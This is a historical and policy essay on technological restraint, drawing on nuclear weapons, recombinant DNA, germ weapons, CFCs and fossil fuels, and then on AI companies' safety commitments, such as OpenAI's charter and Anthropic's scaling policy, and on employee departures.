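Attempts at secrecy succeeded a year later. Once the war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America continued. In February 1940, Szilard held back his paper on how to build a reactor. He also suggested to a government committee that young physicists who gave up publications should get extra pay, because it would otherwise be too much to ask of them. That spring, the head of physics at Columbia persuaded a furious Fermi not to publish a measurement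 showing that carbon would work in a reactor. In May, Louis Turner at Princeton withheld a paper that, without his realizing it, described the easiest route to a bomb.

In June, two physicists at Berkeley published a closely related result because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee, without government involvement, to check papers before journals published them. Breit promised authors that he would eventually publish their papers with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within weeks, his committee controlled all American publication on fission.

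Weart thinks the silence about carbon may have mattered a great deal, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and so relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Other historians doubt this. Mark Walker has argued that German officials knew purer carbon would work but thought it too expensive.

The physicists who kept quiet made a real sacrifice, since scientists build their careers by publishing. But they did it for their own side in a war, and their silence helped that side build the bomb first. Their sacrifice was more like the loyalty of the football fans who paid to help their club than like a slowdown between rivals.

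### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939, Szilard and Eugene Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They asked Albert Einstein to warn the Belgians, and the plan grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed on 2 August. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* quotes Szilard's remark that what most scientists really fear is making fools of themselves. He and Einstein took that risk with the letter, but otherwise they gave up little more than time.

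The government responded as the business-as-usual prediction would lead us to expect. The President appointed a committee, which promised $6,000 for materials. An army officer on the committee said it was naive to expect a new explosive to make much difference to defence. A research director at a carbon company told Szilard that he was a gambling man himself but wasn't sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money. The sum was about $2,000. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, nobody in America did any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

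Szilard then used secrecy to bargain with the government. In February 1940, he told Einstein that he would publish his reactor paper unless the government asked him not to and took some action, and Einstein passed the warning on. In June, the committee's chairman dissolved a group of scientific advisers that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner. He explained that if the project failed, Congress might investigate why the government had spent so much on the advice of recent immigrants. Szilard says the group's dissolution stopped the work for six months.

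Szilard had foreseen the danger of nuclear weapons better than anyone, and he responded by starting an American project because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. That fear was reasonable in 1939 but turned out to be mistaken.

### Who stopped when Germany had no bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American and British programme to build the bomb, for the same reason. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which the project's head, General Leslie Groves, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. He later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave because of this news, not because of Groves's remark.

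Leaving was unpleasant. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He refuted the accusation, but they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, lost his research notes on the way, and moved from nuclear physics to medical research. His departure did not slow the project, so a selfish person with the same beliefs would probably have stayed. Holdren's obituary, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

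Rotblat gives several reasons why the others stayed. Those with a social conscience most often said they were curious to see whether the theory worked, and wanted to leave any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that scientists with a social conscience were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

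This is one man's recollection, forty years later, of what other people were thinking. Many of them also knew less than he did. A group of project scientists in Chicago wrote in June 1945 that they had constantly feared German progress "to the last day of the European war". Staying through the winter of 1944 is therefore weak evidence of indifference. It's harder to excuse staying between Germany's surrender in May and the first test in July, when everyone knew that the original reason for the work no longer applied and the work sped up.

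In *The Franck Report*, those Chicago scientists (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They suggested first demonstrating it to the world's representatives in a desert or on a barren island, and then seeking an agreement to control it. They predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. But they expected it to take ten years to build a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, and the one dropped on Nagasaki that August was already about that powerful.

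The report appeals mostly to American self-interest. Bombs would favour whoever struck first, and American industry was concentrated in a few cities, so the United States had more to fear from an arms race than countries with scattered populations. Even if no agreement was possible, the United States would do better to keep the bomb hidden for longer and extend its lead. Franck and colleagues also thought "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of a treaty. In game theory terms, they believed the great powers faced a trust dilemma.

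The scientists risked annoying their superiors, who later censored parts of the report, but they sent it through official channels and kept their jobs. A government committee considered their advice on 21 June and rejected it.

### Two plans to give up the bomb

The United States then offered to give up the bomb while it was the only country that had it, which a simple theory of self-interest wouldn't predict. The State Department asked five advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan after the two officials who oversaw it.

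The advisers first looked for a way to inspect each country's nuclear plants, but concluded that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for power and making explosive for bombs are nearly the same process, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. A single large plant would need about 300 inspectors. Suspicion would also give every country a reason to cheat first. Barnard and colleagues proposed instead that an international authority run all the dangerous work, from uranium mines to reactors. Any country doing such work for itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed.

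The plan was generous, but it limited the risk to the United States. It would take effect in stages, and the United States wouldn't have to stop making bombs at the start. If the plan collapsed, the United States had to remain "in a relatively secure position" compared with others. The officials who forwarded the plan estimated that the first information America released might save a well-equipped rival one year of a five-year effort to build a bomb.

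Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later. The table compares their terms, using Baruch's speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) and two newspaper reports of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* and *Soviet's Proposal*.

| | Baruch plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **American bombs** | Disposed of once international controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
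| **Dangerous plants** | Run by an international authority | Left in national hands |
| **Punishment of cheats** | International, with no veto for the great powers | Each country punishes its own citizens |

Each plan placed the risk of betrayal on the other side. If Baruch's plan had broken down halfway, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb work while America still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's, America would have destroyed its bombs without a reliable way to know whether the Soviet Union was building some. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that even delegates who applauded Baruch called the ban on vetoes "unrealistic" in private.

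The Soviet position softened a little that autumn, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But when ten countries voted for Baruch's plan on 31 December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked its adoption.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have worked. Some blame Baruch's terms. The historian David Holloway, drawing on documents from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman wouldn't either. If so, Franck and colleagues misjudged the strategic situation, because Stalin would have built the bomb whatever America did. Zaidi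 and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, since the two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. They also found that support for international control could be both wide and cynical, since a government could back a plan because it expected the other side to take the blame for refusing.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the US had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Oppenheimer now chaired the main group of scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission. On 30 October, all eight members present advised against a crash programme, although they thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years.

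They disagreed about what to do if the Soviet Union went ahead. The majority of six, including Oppenheimer, said that America should never build the weapon. They argued that any military use would kill civilians on a vast scale, and that ordinary atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Their case for unilateral restraint was therefore practical as well as moral. Fermi and Rabi, the minority, called the bomb evil in any light, but their advice was more conditional. They wanted America to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. A pledge might hold even without inspectors, because nobody could perfect the weapon without a test that others would detect.

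The Commission itself opposed a crash programme by three votes to two. The military, several members of Congress, and physicists such as Teller wanted to go ahead. On 31 January 1950, Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for a recommendation. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that America then had no choice. America tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller one nine months later.

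Truman treated the decision as a prisoner's dilemma. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, later supported part of that view. He wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on regardless. But Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in the 1970s that America could safely have waited even if the Soviet Union didn't. America had far more atomic bombs and could have caught up soon after a Soviet test.

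The advisers' objections didn't last long in practice. Fermi worked on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after a much better design, which he later called "technically sweet", appeared in 1951. The government still took away his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed the bomb.

### Sacrifices, rivalry and the later treaties

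Foresight led some scientists to make real sacrifices and eventually helped bring about limits on the weapons, but it didn't stop rivalry and momentum from driving their development. The sacrifices were rare and mostly modest. Szilard gave up money, time and credit; Turner and others gave up publications; and Rotblat gave up his field. The largest coordinated sacrifice was the secrecy of 1940, which served one side in a war. When restraint would have meant giving up an advantage over a rival, as in 1946 and 1950, governments refused. People behaved somewhat better than narrow self-interest predicts, but no better than people often do in wartime. Even Rotblat wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

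The physicists' circumstances were also extreme. Few rivals are as frightening as Hitler, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the great powers of the 1940s knew less about each other than today's do. Those differences would make the case too pessimistic a guide to AI, but others suggest it is too optimistic. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger before the negotiations began, governments controlled the technology, and nuclear tests are hard to hide. AI's worst risks are harder to picture, private companies develop most of it, and they can conceal much of their progress.

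Supporters of the hopeful reading point to the treaties that came later. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and years of public alarm about radioactive fallout, America, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and those that had them promised to work towards disarmament. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are still fewer than ten. Scientists who had foreseen the danger deserve some of the credit. Rotblat helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, and he and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

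But the treaties are better evidence of enlightened self-interest than of altruism. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and went on improving their weapons. They also protected their own advantage by discouraging other countries from getting the bomb. Many of the countries that gave up the option of building one had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, although others did not.

America and the Soviet Union accepted limits only once each could destroy the other even after being attacked first. By then, more bombs added little to their security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which making AI more powerful would likewise stop being useful.

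## When have scientists, firms and states given up a technological advantage?

Genetic engineering, biological weapons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and fossil fuels are better guides than nuclear weapons to when people will give up something they still want. Somebody foresaw serious harm from each. The four cases differ in how much people stood to lose by holding back, whether those who held back also had a selfish reason to, and whether anyone could detect cheating.

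### Biologists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and the other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody had yet been harmed. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

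The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these terms into rules for the research it funded, and it began to relax them a few years later because the feared accidents hadn't happened.

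Grace lists the moratorium among many cases where people slowed a valuable technology out of caution, but the sacrifice was small. Since everyone paused together, few biologists lost a discovery to a rival. Two of the letter's signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had invented the main technique, and Stanford applied for a patent on it during the moratorium. The patents earned their universities about $250 million. Biologists also had selfish reasons to be careful, because laboratory workers would have been the first to fall ill and Congress might have imposed stricter rules if scientists had done nothing. Berg's earlier decision is better evidence of conscience because no agreement required it, though he gave up only one experiment.

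Biologists would have found it hard to benefit from breaking the moratorium, because they get credit for a discovery by publishing it. Anyone who cheated would have had to reveal the forbidden experiment or keep quiet about the result. The temptation grew once there was money to be made. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again, and the incident became public that year.

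### One side ends its germ weapons and the other expands them

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, 25 years of work had just produced a successful programme. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years but continued research on defences.

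This restraint was unilateral, since the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return, but it was also in America's interest. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the government to end the programme, argued that the United States had no reason to show other countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while germ weapons could allow a poorer country to threaten it for the first time. The United States therefore lost very little security by giving up the programme, even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

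The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons and took effect in 1975. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), a written submission to the US Congress, reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. By Leitenberg's account, the two superpowers had removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection from an earlier British draft.

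The discoveries in molecular genetics that led Berg and his colleagues to pause gave the Soviet military a reason to speed up its work. Its programme aimed to use the new genetics to make germs deadlier, hardier and more resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order, though the weapons in the stockpile in 1990 still used older strains.

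Fear of America may have contributed to the Soviet decision. After Nixon's announcement, and until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that America still had a secret programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* cites a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas for the view that this may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. But Leitenberg told Congress that, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, he thought the deception hadn't affected the decision. Soviet intelligence never found a place where the supposed American work could be going on. If he is right, the Soviet leaders weren't in a trust dilemma, because they wanted the weapons whatever America did.

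For years, nobody outside the Soviet Union could prove that it had a biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only when the director of one of the programme's laboratories defected in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviets as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the officials who ran it in their jobs. In 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

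The convention still has no inspection system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that member states were trying to agree on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, before a conference in 2027. They had five days of negotiation left after their August meeting.

### DuPont changes its mind

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer and destroy it, letting through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, called the theory unproven but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were dangerous. It looked for substitutes but largely gave up in the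 early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for them.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont supported international limits, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But on 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't justify a dramatic cut. Eleven days later a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere as well. Later that month, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

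The new evidence clearly mattered, and the timing suggests that DuPont meant its promise. But keeping the promise cost DuPont little, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes once a ban created a market for them. By 1986, American rules also looked likely, and a treaty would put DuPont's foreign competitors under similar rules. A selfish company with the same information might well have done the same thing at about the same time.

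Governments also had unusually strong reasons to agree. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost about $21 billion and bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing cancer deaths over many decades, even if no other country took part. The estimated benefits were more than sixty times the cost, so the United States should have been willing to act alone.

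Other countries, especially poor ones, had less to gain. The OECD describes the ozone layer as a commons, because a ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released. A country that stayed out would still benefit from other countries' cuts. In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett assumes that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty works only if it changes those interests. He thinks the Montreal Protocol did this but most environmental treaties don't.

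The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members couldn't buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty or sell to them, and poor countries that joined could get money to help them switch. Suppose a country saves 10 a year by staying out and using cheap CFCs, but would lose trade worth 20 a year if every other country joined, and proportionately less if only some did. It gains by joining once more than half of its trading partners have. If the treaty also pays it 4 a year, it gains by joining once more than 30% have. Every country that joins gives the rest a stronger reason to follow. The protocol couldn't take effect until countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country risked being bound by a weak treaty with few members.

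India is the best example. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to make and use more CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. It signed in 1992, as the market for its exports shrank and other countries offered to pay for its switch away from CFCs.

Cheating was also detectable, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again. Countries have now ended nearly all production of CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments extended the treaty to limit those too.

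### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Oil companies had more to lose. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, examines how much ExxonMobil knew about global warming. It reviews 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists, and identifies 16 forecasts of global temperature from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic colleagues.

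| | ExxonMobil's forecasts | Academic and government forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67% (72% for its own models) | 69% |
| Uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |

A skill score of 100% means a perfect forecast, and a score of zero means the forecast was no better than assuming no change in temperature. Ten of the 16 forecasts matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. That number rose to 12 when Supran and colleagues adjusted for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. Exxon's scientists also expected the human effect on temperature to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that it had detected this effect.

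Exxon's public statements differed from its scientists' forecasts. An internal memo of 1988 advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Its chief executive Lee Raymond said in 1999 that forecasts rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million. In 1982, Exxon's own scientists had forecast a difference of 1.3°C.

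Supran and Oreskes have advised some of the people suing Exxon, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record. A better objection is that the science was hardly secret. Five of the 12 documents containing forecasts were published papers, and governments had equally good forecasts of their own and did little with them. Exxon's managers could also have used the replacement argument, since other companies would have sold more oil if Exxon had stopped. That might excuse continuing to sell oil, but it can't excuse misleading people about the danger, which made it harder for governments to agree on limits that would have bound Exxon's competitors too.

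The climate treaties haven't changed countries' incentives as the Montreal Protocol did. Shortly before signing the Paris Agreement in 2015, India announced that it would double its coal production. Inside Climate News quotes Barrett as saying that the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders". In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) doubts that countries would believe a threat to restrict trade, as the Montreal Protocol did, or regard it as legitimate. The ban on trade in CFCs affected a few kinds of product, but almost everything takes energy to make, so a country that cut off trade over carbon would hurt itself badly. He suggests separate, linked agreements for individual gases instead.

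### When restraint held

The table treats the United States and the Soviet Union separately, because they made opposite choices about the same weapons.

| | Who foresaw the harm | What restraint cost | Selfish reason for restraint | Could others see cheating? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | The biologists doing the work | A seven-month delay, then precautions | Avoiding infection and stricter laws | Usually, once someone published | Biologists complied and later relaxed the rules |
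| **Biological weapons, US** | Scientists and officials | A weapon it hardly needed | Keeping cheap weapons from poorer countries | Barely | It ended its programme |
| **Biological weapons, USSR** | Scientists and officials | A promising new weapon | Weak, in its leaders' view | Barely | It secretly expanded its programme |
| **CFCs** | University chemists | About 2% of DuPont's revenue, and dearer refrigerators | Less cancer, and a market for substitutes | Yes | Countries ended nearly all production |
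| **Fossil fuels** | University, government and company scientists | Oil companies' main business, and cheap energy for everyone | Weak for any one company or country | Yes, for emissions | Emissions kept rising |

Somebody had foresight in every case, so foresight doesn't explain why restraint succeeded in some and failed in others. Restraint held when the people who had to practise it gave up fairly little and also had a selfish reason for it, and it failed when they would have had to give up something they valued highly for a benefit that went mostly to others. We would expect this pattern from the business-as-usual prediction.

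The ability to detect cheating mattered less than one might expect. The United States kept to its decision to give up biological weapons although nobody could have inspected it thoroughly, and countries keep burning coal although everyone can see how much they burn. Detection helps when others are willing to act on it, as they were with CFCs. The number of people who have to agree probably matters too. A few dozen laboratories could do the experiments that Berg wanted to stop, and a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, while billions of people burn fossil fuels. But having few parties doesn't guarantee compliance, since the Biological Weapons Convention depended mainly on two governments and one of them cheated from the start.

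We can't tell from four technologies which of these conditions matters most, because low costs, selfish reasons and small numbers tended to occur together. Cost is also easier to judge afterwards. DuPont had little idea in 1980 how cheaply it could replace CFCs, and it found out partly because the prospect of limits gave it a reason to look. Insisting on restraint can therefore make it less expensive. Except perhaps for those who worked on germ weapons, nobody in these cases thought that carrying on might soon kill them and everyone they knew, so the cases provide little evidence about how people behave when they do think so.

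### Valuable technologies that people left unused

AI Impacts has looked for cases where restraint was expensive. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples of people who could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on them. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes:

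- Geoengineering, here meaning the release of particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments.
- Nuclear power would save some countries tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, but Italy banned it and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
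- Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines more than a month sooner. The first one for a Covid vaccine took place only after several vaccines had won approval in the usual way.

These values are rough. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a page of the same project, estimates the loss from avoiding nuclear power at only $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

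The most serious doubt about these cases, which AI Impacts itself raises, is that the people who held back might not have gained much by going ahead. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, whoever owns the plant. Pfizer might have sold about as many vaccines if it had started two months earlier.

That explanation fits geoengineering less well. Even with the lowest estimate of the benefit and the highest estimate of the cost, the benefit is a hundred times the cost. A country acting alone would therefore come out ahead if it received more than 1% of the benefit, as several large countries surely would. But the estimates leave out the anger of other governments and the risk of dangerous side effects. These countries may also just be waiting, since most of the damage from warming is still to come.

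Even where the temptation was real, the restraint often came from ordinary incentives. AI Impacts notes that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so caution is good for their careers. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would probably have been ruined. Other people's moral concerns created these penalties, and once they existed, even a purely selfish executive would have followed the rules. Altruism can therefore restrain a technology even when the people who control it are not altruistic, as long as enough other people care and can punish them.

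The project can't show how often restraint occurs, because it looks for cases of restraint, partly by brainstorming and asking around. The researcher Matthijs Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis. Restraint in 160 cases would be a remarkable record if people had faced 200 such temptations but a poor one if they had faced 10,000, and nobody has counted the temptations. The project could also undercount restraint, because people may forget a technology that researchers dropped early, before it had a name or a market.

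An unused technology does not always mean that somebody held back. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She fairly takes this as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people think, but nobody was resisting penicillin, so the case also shows that neglect can look like restraint. Her clearer examples of restraint include the American ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. Countries have also mostly refrained from genetically altering babies, without any treaty between them, and China imprisoned a scientist who did it.

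AI Impacts expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than they could from nuclear power or geoengineering. A commenter on the forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to support strict rules. Restraint would also have to be more complete than with nuclear power. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants avoids about half the danger. If a single AI system could threaten the whole world, rules that stopped nine companies out of ten might prevent very little of the harm.

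## What have AI companies, their staff and governments done since they came to expect powerful AI?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected powerful AI long before most people did, and both companies began by promising to put safety ahead of money or speed. Such promises are easy to keep while a company is small and the technology seems far away. The companies' behavior after the promises became hard to keep is better evidence of their motives.

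### Promises and what became of them

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors promised $1 billion but gave about $135 million, far less than the cost of the computing power it needed. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a company that could take investors' money. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

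In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would end the non-profit's control over the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were defending that control. The reorganization it completed that October abolished the limits on investors' returns, which had begun to make raising money harder. The non-profit received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

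OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a more radical promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it would have to admit that the rival was both ahead and careful. It did not invoke the clause for Anthropic, and in the autumn of 2026 it released models that compete with Anthropic's.

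Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says they hoped a company that built AI carefully would push others to do the same, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. This adds to the replacement argument, because a careful newcomer might improve its rivals as well as beat them. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

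Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good along with shareholders' profits. In 2023 it described a trust whose members own no shares and would come to choose most of the directors. This arrangement protects the company's mission from ordinary pressure by investors, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent.

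In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot but chose not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race among AI companies. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. No law or accident had forced Anthropic to wait, and it lost the chance to be first in what became a huge market. This is probably the best example of unilateral restraint by an AI company, although Anthropic was small and may also have doubted that its product was ready.

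A year later Anthropic formalized such restraint in its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2025, staff warned that a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was then closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), he postponed the release, and after almost a week of tests the team concluded that the model wasn't dangerous enough to hold back.

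On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's argument that one developer pausing while careless ones carried on could result in "a world that is less safe". Time reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

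Anthropic replaced a promise to stop whatever others do with one that depends on what others do. A company in a trust dilemma would make this change, but so would a company that had never meant to stop. The timing looks bad for Anthropic, though it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Six weeks after dropping the promise, the company revealed Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic restricted access to selected organizations. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

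### What individuals gave up

OpenAI's staff have shown that they can act together when they want to. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees (over 90%) threatened to leave unless he came back. No protest about safety has been nearly as large. Many of the employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

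Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. He refused, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, or some 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's vested shares, so he lost nothing in the end, but he didn't know that when he refused. His refusal is one of the clearest costly signals from AI staff, because a selfish person who was leaving anyway would have signed.

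Two months later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. That August, Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. This was a large drop, but these were the employees who worried most, and several moved to well-paid jobs at Anthropic.

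Worried employees later left Anthropic too. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Jon Benton quit around the end of August 2026 and said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, warning that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. He estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the decade. Anthropic went public ten weeks later, so anyone who left in September may have forfeited unvested shares just before they became easy to sell, but would have kept any vested shares.

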